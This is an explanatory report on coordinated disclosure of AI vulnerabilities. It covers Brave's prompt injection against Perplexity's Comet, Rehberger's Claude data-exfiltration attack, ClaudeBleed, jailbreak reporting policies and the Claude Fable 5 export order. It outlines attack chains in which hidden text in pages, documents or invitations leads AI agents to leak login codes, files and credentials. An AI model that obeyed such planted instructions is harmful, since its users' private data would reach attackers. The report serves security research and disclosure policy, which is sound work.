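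*iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes Esser as saying that Calif had already told Apple about the vulnerabilities or would do so soon. Apple may therefore have learned of some of them after the audience at Calif's demonstration had seen their effect. In CERT/CC's terms, public awareness of those vulnerabilities would then have come before Apple's, even though Calif was keeping the method private. A place on a conference programme is thus poor evidence that the developer has received a report, as the MIT students' subway talk had already shown.

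In November, Calif released a video of another jailbreak, this time on a phone in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people who expect sophisticated attacks. Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* reported that Calif again gave the public no details, and that the phone remained compromised after its owner installed the October update. An update that fixes a vulnerability does not necessarily remove an attacker who already has access to the phone.

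### What a viewer can recover

Calif could show its jailbreak safely because the attack was in code that never appeared on screen. But several prompts in the Gemini paper are short enough to read in 20 seconds, so a presenter who opened the malicious invitation on stage would have shown the audience nearly everything it needed to repeat the attack.

A recording lets viewers study an attack prompt after the live demonstration ends. The DEF CON session *Invoking Gemini Agents with a Google Calendar Invite*, by Nassi, Yair and Cohen, included seven attack chains and is on YouTube. Blurring the prompt in the published video keeps it private only if nobody in the room photographed it. A presenter can avoid this problem by filming the demonstration beforehand with the prompt out of shot, as long as the assistant does not repeat the prompt in its reply.

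Slides and papers are usually more useful to an attacker than the demonstration, because they explain what the audience saw. In the Gemini case, someone who missed both talks could copy the prompts from the paper. Printing them was easier to defend because Google said it had already protected its users. But the prompts still gave attackers a starting point for attacking other companies' assistants, which may not have had the same defences.

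**Released tools** help people who could not have followed the explanation, as the Metasploit exploit for the DNS flaw did. Esser said Calif did not plan to release a ready-made tool but might publish a demonstration of the technique later. Menow warned readers that the announcement did not prove that any file already offered for download as Calif's jailbreak was genuine.

Press coverage can reveal more than the presenter intended. When Zwaan later broke the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Techzine read the whole conversation and printed parts of it. A presenter who withholds a prompt from an audience but shows it to a journalist has to agree with the journalist on what not to print.

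A video that hides the method still shows viewers which product is vulnerable and what the attack can achieve. That may be enough for them to start experimenting on an AI assistant, since anyone with an account can type in variations. Reconstructing an iPhone attack used to require rare skills, but AI is making it easier. iTnews, citing the news site Decrypt, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped Calif build an attack on Mac computers in less than a week.

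A recording of a successful attack shows that it worked once, on one account and one version of the model, but not how many attempts failed. The attack might work every time or only once in fifty tries, and a developer needs to know which to decide how urgently to respond. Finders can include the success rate in their report to the developer without publishing it.

The fix can also reveal what a careful presenter left out. Apple's October update repaired 163 vulnerabilities, and Apple publicly credited Calif with finding some of them. Anyone who wanted to reconstruct the jailbreak could start with those, which would be faster than searching through all 163.

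## The Comet browser: details published after a fix that did not hold

Two weeks after the Black Hat talk on Gemini, the browser company Brave published details of a prompt injection attack on Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Brave had tested Perplexity's fix a week earlier and thought it worked. Within five days of publication, Brave added a note that the weakness was still there.

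Comet's assistant can read pages, follow links and fill in forms in the user's own browser session, including on sites where the user is logged in. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the model the page's text without separating it from the user's request. In their video, a user clicks to have Comet summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contains hidden instructions. With no further action from the user, the assistant gives the attacker the user's email address and a login code from the user's Gmail, which is enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

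### Twenty-six days from report to publication

All the dates below except the last come from Brave's own published list. On 25 August, Willison (2025) mentioned the added note in *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on Brave's post of the same name, so Brave must have written the note by then.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since previous step | Days since report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the weakness and reports it | – | 0 |
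| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix | 2 | 2 |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details | 1 | 3 |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication | 14 | 17 |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the fix works | 2 | 19 |
| 20 August | Brave publishes | 7 | 26 |
| By 25 August | Brave adds that the weakness remains and reports it again | Up to 5 | Up to 31 |

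Brave's last listed test before it gave notice on 11 August had shown the attack still working, so Brave had apparently decided to publish with or without a fix. An apparent fix came two days later. The notice may have hurried Perplexity, or Perplexity may have been about to finish the fix anyway. Brave published nine days after giving notice instead of seven.

Perplexity had much less than the 90 days many finders allow, but more time than some press accounts suggest. SQ Magazine dates Brave's first report to 11 August, the day of the notice, and PPC Land's timeline dates it to 20 August, the day of publication.

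Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, told CNET, "This vulnerability is fixed," and said the company had worked directly with Brave to find and repair it. Brave wrote in its note that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here". Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the attack in the report but not close variations of it. Nasr and colleagues made the same distinction between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability when they wrote about ChatGPT's memorised data.

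On 20 August, Brave could reasonably have thought that the fix had been deployed before the public knew of the weakness, which is the order CERT/CC prefers. If the fix never covered the whole weakness, the case was actually in the state CERT/CC labels VfdPXa, with the attack public and no complete fix. Brave's post explained each stage of the attack, so a skilled reader could probably have reproduced it.

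### Why a retest can pass while the weakness remains

A model's output varies between runs, so a malicious page may take over the assistant once and fail the next time. If the attack still succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all *n* independent retests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, that chance is about 60% with ten retests (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% with fifty (0.95⁵⁰).

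| Success rate after the fix | Chance that 10 retests all miss it | Chance that 50 retests all miss it | Retests needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Under 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |

Brave does not say how many times it ran its final test. Ten manual attempts would seem fairly careful but would probably miss an attack that works one time in twenty. If 1,000 Comet users asked for a summary of the page, such an attack would still take over about 50 accounts.

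The calculation assumes that the retests are independent, which they may not be. If a filter recognises the exact wording that the finder reported, it will block every retest that uses that wording, so a hundred retests provide almost no more evidence about the fix than one.

Small changes in wording can determine whether an attack works. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet in April 2025, before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of a malicious page. One attack contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had corrected the spelling before a retest could have concluded that Perplexity had fixed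 the problem, even if it had changed nothing.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch. Comet launched on 9 July, according to PPC Land, and 16 days later Brave found another way to read a user's Gmail.

Polley also co-wrote *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger test of wording. The researchers tried injections on seven AI models across 1,024 tasks from a collection gathered mostly from live websites. With the original wording, the attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then had AI models rewrite each failed injection in response to what the target had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

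Part of that increase comes from making 64 attempts instead of one. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts with a 0.49% chance each would succeed on about 27% of tasks. The rewritten attacks succeeded on 65.23%, so the rewriting probably helped a lot. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, but the attacks succeeded on only 30.66%. The attacks probably failed almost every time on some tasks and worked much more often on others, so a finder who retests one page learns little about the rest.

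On 1 October 2025, six weeks after its first post, Brave reported that Comet would also obey nearly invisible text in a screenshot. According to Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, this got past the usual checks on text. Chen and colleagues found that results differed even between text versions of the same page. Of the attacks that one model, GPT-OSS 20B, detected, it noticed 18.49% in only one of three versions.

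Testing the filter separately from the assistant can be misleading too. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on malicious pages and, separately, to say whether the pages contained an attack. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the malicious instructions, it also identified the attack when asked to look for one.

Inspecting the defence would answer some of these questions, but finders couldn't do that because Comet's chat and agent sessions run on Perplexity's servers. Brave could see how the assistant behaved on 13 August, but not whether Perplexity had changed how Comet handled web pages or just added a filter for Brave's example, or whether the same defence was still running a week later. Outsiders had little other evidence. The MIT AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations or third-party tests of Comet, and Trail of Bits did not describe its audit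 publicly until February 2026.

### Whether Brave should have published

Publication gave users a warning they could act on, for example by not using the assistant while logged in to their email or bank. It also came while relatively few users were exposed, because in August Perplexity offered Comet only to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. Perplexity made the browser free to everyone on 2 October, 43 days after Brave's post.

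Some evidence suggests that publicity puts pressure on Perplexity. The security company ActiveFence published another prompt injection against Comet that October, and wrote in an update to *Perplexing* (2025) that Perplexity had then reassessed the weakness and classified it as more serious. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's own website, credits Brave's work with influencing other companies too. It says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser, though Sahib has an obvious interest in that account.

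The case against publication is that Brave explained how to attack a product that was still vulnerable. Its later note also revealed that attacks could still succeed, much as Matasano's blog entry confirmed Flake's guess about the DNS flaw. But Brave did not describe the variation that had worked, so its note was much less useful to an attacker than Matasano's entry.

Brave's warning to users was easier to justify than its explanation of the attack after one apparently successful retest. Waiting for a complete fix might have meant never publishing, since OpenAI concedes that such attacks are unlikely ever to disappear entirely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. But Brave could have published the warning and the video's outcome on 20 August and kept the stages of the attack private for a few more weeks of testing. Users would have benefited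 almost as much. The delay would not have stopped skilled attackers, because hiding instructions in web pages was already a familiar technique, but it would have made the attack harder for everyone else to copy.

Brave also had a commercial interest in the result, because it makes a competing browser and was developing similar abilities for its own assistant, Leo. Chaikin and Sahib write that they found the weakness while comparing Leo with other products, and their post ends by promising to explain how Brave will protect its nearly 100 million users. Perplexity accepted the report and tried to fix the weakness, so Brave's interest gives more reason to question the post's timing and tone than its finding.

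Willison thought Brave was in no position to criticise. He expected that nobody could build a safe browser extension of this kind, and he doubted Brave's main proposal, to separate the user's instructions clearly from web page content. He wrote that researchers had been trying to do that for nearly three years and nobody had shown a convincing method.

A later University of Washington study found four of seven AI browsers vulnerable, including Comet, according to Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Brave's Leo was among the three with stronger protection. Perplexity and OpenAI objected that the researchers had not demonstrated a complete attack. The ranking may partly reflect how much each assistant can do, since one with fewer abilities gives an attacker less to exploit.

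Brave gave Perplexity even less time for the screenshot attack, publishing on 21 October, 20 days after reporting it. It had sent notice of publication the day after the report, and its post listed no fix. In the same post, Brave held back a weakness in another browser, Opera Neon, at Opera's request. Brave was evidently willing to delay for a company that asked, but it is unclear from its posts whether Perplexity ever did. On 22 October, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", a much more cautious statement than Dwyer's in August.

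### Failed fixes in 2026

Perplexity issued another incomplete fix in January 2026, but this time the finder delayed publication. Zenity, the company behind AgentFlayer, had reported to Perplexity on 22 October 2025 that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, Perplexity produced a fix on 23 January, 93 days after the report. Four days later, Zenity found that writing a file's address in a different form bypassed the fix, and extended the disclosure window from 90 days to 120. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it two days later. Zenity (2026) announced the findings on 3 March, 132 days after the report.

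Perplexity's main fix was a rule in Comet's code that stops the assistant from opening local files, whatever the model decides. A rule like this should give the same result every time, so a tester doesn't need 59 attempts to learn whether it blocks a particular address. The first version failed because it did not cover every form of address. Zenity also knew what Perplexity had changed, which made it easier to decide what to test.

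Deciding when to publish a weakness is harder when several products share it, because some fixes may work while others fail. In June 2026, the security company LayerX described a way to make six AI browsers and browser extensions reveal login details by persuading them that they were playing a game. LayerX had reported the weakness to OpenAI in October 2025 and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. It listed OpenAI's product as fixed and Anthropic's patch as failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the findings on 24 June, 149 days after LayerX's report to Anthropic. LayerX's article described the attack to everyone at once, including people who wanted to use it against the products that were still vulnerable.

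LayerX was less patient with ClaudeBleed, another weakness, which let other Chrome extensions send instructions to Anthropic's Claude extension as if they came from the user. LayerX reported it on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew and that a coming release would remove the faulty component. The version released on 6 May kept the component but added requests for the user's approval, which LayerX found a way around. LayerX then published its findings with a video of the attack working on the updated version.

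Whether Anthropic has fixed ClaudeBleed depends on how broadly one defines it. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote that researchers had bypassed the partial fix within a day, but that the bug was now closed. Another security company, Manifold Security, reported two related flaws on 21 May, and TechRadar wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic had stopped other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary instructions, but one of these flaws still let them start any of nine preset tasks by faking a user's click.

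Manifold said the gap remained in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and there was still no patch a week later. Journalists could check part of this because the extension's code runs on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and confirmed that it still contained the mechanisms behind the attack.

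## Reports that AI developers reject or rule out of scope

Perplexity accepted Brave's report, so the two companies disagreed only about the fix and the timing. In other cases, including some of the AgentFlayer attacks, the developer tells the finder that there is nothing to fix. The finder then has no repair to wait for, but the rejection may be a mistake.

### What finders have agreed to

CERT/CC lets a finder publish at once if the developer turns down a proposed embargo. HackerOne, a platform through which many companies receive and pay for vulnerability reports, is much stricter. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last updated in July 2026, a rejected report is harder to publish than one about a vulnerability the developer has fixed. By default, a report that the developer has marked "Resolved" becomes public within 30 days of a request to disclose it, unless either side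 objects. If the developer closed the report as "Informative" or "Not Applicable", both sides must agree to publish it.

Developers can also turn off disclosure for their whole programme, including for reports they have rejected. If a developer ignores a disclosure request for 180 days, despite reminders at least every 30 days, the finder may publish only if the programme's policy allows it. A developer can therefore decide that a finding is not a vulnerability and still keep it private.

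Anthropic's policy is friendlier, but the same rules apply. In the bug bounty terms it posted in May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. It also asks finders not to reveal "a discovered vulnerability" until it confirms in writing that they may. A finder could argue that this request no longer covers a finding once Anthropic has decided it is not a vulnerability. But Anthropic also tells finders to follow HackerOne's guidelines, which cover rejected reports.

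### Rehberger's report on Claude

In autumn 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had a report rejected within an hour. Anthropic had recently given internet access to Claude's code-execution feature, which runs programs in an isolated environment. By default, the feature could reach only a short list of approved sites. Most were sites for downloading software, but the list also included Anthropic's API.

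Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows how an attacker could use that entry. When a user asked Claude to analyse a malicious document, hidden instructions made it collect private data, such as the user's last conversation, and upload the data to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes.

Rehberger reported this attack through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, telling him it was explicitly out of scope because it concerned model safety. He disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He published an explanation and a video of the attack, but withheld the exact text of the injection.

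On 30 October he added an update saying that Anthropic had confirmed this kind of data theft was in scope and had blamed a process problem for closing his report. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic told him this only after he had published. The report, rejection, publication and correction all took place within five days.

A policy that Anthropic (2026) retired the following May shows how a reviewer could make this mistake. It excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Every prompt injection involves fooling a model, so a reviewer who considered only that could exclude them all. But Rehberger's main proposal was to let the isolated environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which did not involve changing the model.

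Without the mistake, Rehberger would probably have waited before publishing, because he had given other companies 90 or 120 days earlier that year. He does not mention an appeal before publication in his account. A week's notice, such as Brave gave Perplexity, might have been enough for someone more senior to look at the report again, although the publicity may have been what made Anthropic reconsider.

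Publication gave users information they could act on, either by switching off network access or by choosing the permitted sites themselves. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending information to strangers, and had advised people to watch it and stop it if necessary. But as Rehberger pointed out, a user could still have assumed that the default list of sites was safe.

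### The same weakness in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that Cowork had the weakness Rehberger had reported. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) linked to the demonstration on 14 January, 81 days after Rehberger's report.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of property documents and uploads a file with hidden instructions. Cowork then sends a loan estimate containing financial details and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, without asking the user for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.

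PromptArmor credited Rehberger with the discovery and wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness without fixing it. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for "suspicious actions". PromptArmor justified publishing by arguing that users could follow this advice more easily if they had seen what an attack looked like.

A new embargo would probably have protected little. The weakness had been public since October, before Cowork came out, and anyone who had read Rehberger's post could have tried the same attack on launch day. PromptArmor still gave both attackers and users some useful information by confirming that the weakness had carried over and showing the malicious request in a screenshot.

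On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's isolated environment and change how it interacted with the API. If Rehberger had waited the usual 90 days, he could have published on 23 January, a week after Apostol's article. It is doubtful that users would have had a fix by then, although Anthropic might have worked faster if it had classified his report correctly.

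Anthropic's May 2026 terms treat findings in a research preview as "non-core" for the first month after release. This presumably means a smaller reward, which would give finders less reason to report privately during that month.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger already had a lot of experience with companies that didn't fix vulnerabilities when he reported the Claude weakness. In August 2025 he had published a post almost every day about attacks on AI agents, mostly coding agents. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Judging by their titles, 27 concern 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. The other two are about research agents in general and an experimental AI virus. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), Rehberger's later conference paper, reports more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities.

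Rehberger reported the vulnerabilities to the companies before publishing them. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), some companies produced a fix within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering him. He did not say how many vulnerabilities were still unfixed when he published them. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and found "an alarming number of cases" in which the company had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. He thought that in most of these cases a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

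In several posts, Rehberger said he was publishing so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about risk. The project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), adds that he wanted to hold unresponsive companies to account and get the industry to assess reports and fix vulnerabilities faster.

Like Brave, Rehberger could have warned users without publishing the attacks. Willison's summaries quote the injected text from two posts about OpenHands, a coding agent, so anyone could copy those attacks. The text was simple enough that an attacker could easily have written something similar, which limits the harm but also means Rehberger had little reason to include it. He was more careful with Claude that October.

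Alongside the series, Rehberger was due to give three conference talks in August. He announced that he would demonstrate partly different attacks at two of the events, HITCON in Taiwan and Out of the Box in Bangkok. Some of these attacks took control of a programmer's computer. A company that had ignored his private report could expect him to present the vulnerability in a talk as well as on a blog.

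### Findings that developers consider harmless

Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争* (2026), a Japanese summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes a dispute over several weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that Microsoft ruled out of scope. Microsoft says it may reject a finding if, for example, the attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals only information that needs little protection.

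One finding was a way to upload file types that Copilot was supposed to refuse. A finder who does this in their own session bypasses a restriction but doesn't reach anyone else's data, so Microsoft's position is reasonable if the upload leads to nothing more. Rehberger's attack on Claude would easily pass a test based on access to other people's data, because it moved files from one person's account to another's.

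Other rejections depend on how much responsibility the developer assigns to the user. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes a weakness that the developer did not consider a security issue because users can mark a project as untrusted. Tenable published it anyway. Submitting the report had taken 28 days because GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable eventually found that the product's instructions allowed reports to Microsoft instead.

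Developers can also disagree about the same weakness. Paz's *Poisoned Typeface* describes a LayerX experiment in which a web page used a custom font to show visitors dangerous instructions, while an AI assistant reading the page's code found only harmless text. All 11 assistants tested told the user that the page was safe. LayerX contacted the affected companies, and all except Microsoft called the finding out of scope. In such a case, the finder may owe nothing more to the companies that declined the report, but publishing would still leave Microsoft without the time it needs for a fix.

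Academic papers probably understate how often developers reject findings. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, lists 15 reported security issues but leaves out some that developers considered intended behaviour. The researchers still thought the omitted issues were serious, because ordinary actions such as searching the web could trigger them.

Accepting a report does not always help users either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic rated Aonan Guan's prompt injection against its GitHub agent 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It paid him $100 and added to the security guidance in its documentation, but published no advisory. Anthropic's later bounty terms set the same payment for reports that lead to a new warning in the documentation. GitHub first dismissed Guan's report about its own agent as a known issue that it could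 not reproduce, but later paid him $500.

A developer can also stop responding after a report is rejected. On 15 December 2025 the security company Mindgard told Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, that the tool would run a malicious program hidden in a project as soon as someone opened the project on Windows. This was an ordinary software flaw that could be exploited without fooling a model. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* says that Cursor's head of security eventually blamed the lack of a reply on a failed automatic process and invited Mindgard into a private HackerOne programme. The report was closed there as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor, which then stopped responding.

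Mindgard published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first report, while the flaw was still unfixed. HackerOne's current rules advise anyone who intends to publish to stay out of private programmes. A finder in Mindgard's position may therefore have to choose between getting a report read and staying free to publish it. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems and benefits from the attention. But it waited seven months, which is a long time by any standard in use, and its post told users how to protect themselves.

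### What 264 disclosure policies cover

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how common such exclusions are. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and the web for a disclosure policy. They then classified all 422 passages about AI. To check the method, two of the researchers independently classified 100 of the passages and largely agreed.

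They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the remaining 8% offered only a contact address. AI risks were mentioned by 48 companies, or 18%. Among companies that build their own models, 48% mentioned AI and 8% lacked a reporting channel.

The policies that did mention AI were much more likely to accept some kinds of finding than others:

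| Kind of finding | Times included | Times excluded | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages rest on small numbers, but they show a clear pattern. Companies generally accept a finding that they can describe as a breach of ordinary security, and often exclude one defined by the trick used on the model or the text it produces. They are likelier to accept a report that "an attacker can read another user's files" than one that "the model obeys hidden instructions", even if the attack is the same. Rehberger could have used either description.

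The study covers written policies up to August 2025, not how companies handled actual reports. Only seven companies explicitly refused all AI reports, while 115 accepted vulnerability reports under policies that did not mention AI. Cursor was one of the 115, and it had previously fixed prompt injection flaws. A company whose policy omits AI may still accept a finding, but the finder cannot predict whether it will.

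### Where to report a jailbreak

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Rich Barton-Cooper works for MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

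The two exceptions both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a finder must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose May 2026 terms invite anyone to email details of a jailbreak, although that helps only if someone reads the emails.

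In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address that xAI's bounty policy recommends. He included screenshots of several dangerous answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

CERT/CC's terms would let a finder publish after that kind of silence, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to release a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Publishing Rehberger's finding helped the people at risk because they could change a setting. A jailbreak prompt for making chemical weapons wouldn't help potential victims protect themselves, and someone who wants to build such a weapon could use it immediately. The finder withholds the prompt because it could harm strangers, and that reason remains whether the developer accepts the report, rejects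 it or never answers. Withholding the prompt doesn't require hiding that the model is vulnerable or that the developer failed to respond.

Developers give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. According to the Google policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session", and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI's policy describes model safety issues as unsuitable for a bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly". The argument about the user's own session holds when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when they get weapons instructions, which endanger people outside the session.

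Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect a legal motive, since a written record of a known risk could help people who later sue the developer. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

Google mainly argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to use the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe but sends no acknowledgement, and another is a form for reporting unlawful content, with no promise of action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take so long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

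Within weeks of Zou and colleagues' paper, developers had blocked the published strings but not the method behind them, which gives both sides some evidence. To block even one jailbreak, a developer needs to know how it works, and Google's feedback buttons don't collect that information.

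## Claude Fable 5: public posts, a private report and an export order

In June 2026 Amazon researchers privately reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The report got a much stronger response than the one Barton-Cooper had sent to xAI. The US government put the model under export control, and Anthropic took it offline for almost three weeks. Around the same time, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, publicly claimed to have broken the same model. The two findings are separate, and only Amazon's seems to have led to the export order.

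Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 is the public version, with safety classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody eventually would.

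### Pliny's posts

VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards by using several AI agents and breaking sensitive requests into smaller pieces. He posted screenshots of answers about cyberattacks and chemistry. He also published what he described as Fable 5's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

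Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not written some of these answers, and that others contained only general information from public sources. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards and obtained dangerous content, its test for a real jailbreak. A user can talk a model out of its usual refusal and still be blocked by a classifier. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* suggests that the two sides applied different standards and that neither was necessarily acting in bad faith.

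If Pliny did get past the classifiers, his posts made the weakness public immediately, but if Anthropic is right that he didn't, he had no vulnerability to disclose. Screenshots don't prove which model wrote an answer, so they can't settle this. Anthropic was better placed to check, since it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks, but it also had an interest in the result. The leaked system prompt matters less, because Anthropic doesn't treat such leaks as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its system prompts anyway.

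### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

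Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that the White House had asked for the tests. If Amazon began testing after the launch, as Herrera and Nolan reported, Anthropic had the finding for at most about two days before the government heard of it.

Telling officials about a vulnerability is not public disclosure, and none of CERT/CC's six events occurs when a finder does so. But in this case, telling officials gave the report to people who could shut the product down and had made no agreement with Anthropic about time for repairs. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It did not say whether those companies had found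 anything themselves.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials and then Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic shuts off both models |
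| 13 June | David Sacks, a White House adviser, gives his account of the dispute |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan's source on the Anthropic side said that the ultimatum came without warning. According to The Decoder, the 90-minute limit came with the written order, not the 1 p.m. call. If so, Anthropic missed the deadline by hours. Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, and the script lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

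Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it blocked all users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order restricted the models, not the jailbreak, so it applied whether or not anyone had "published" the jailbreak as the export rules define the term.

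### What became public about Amazon's method

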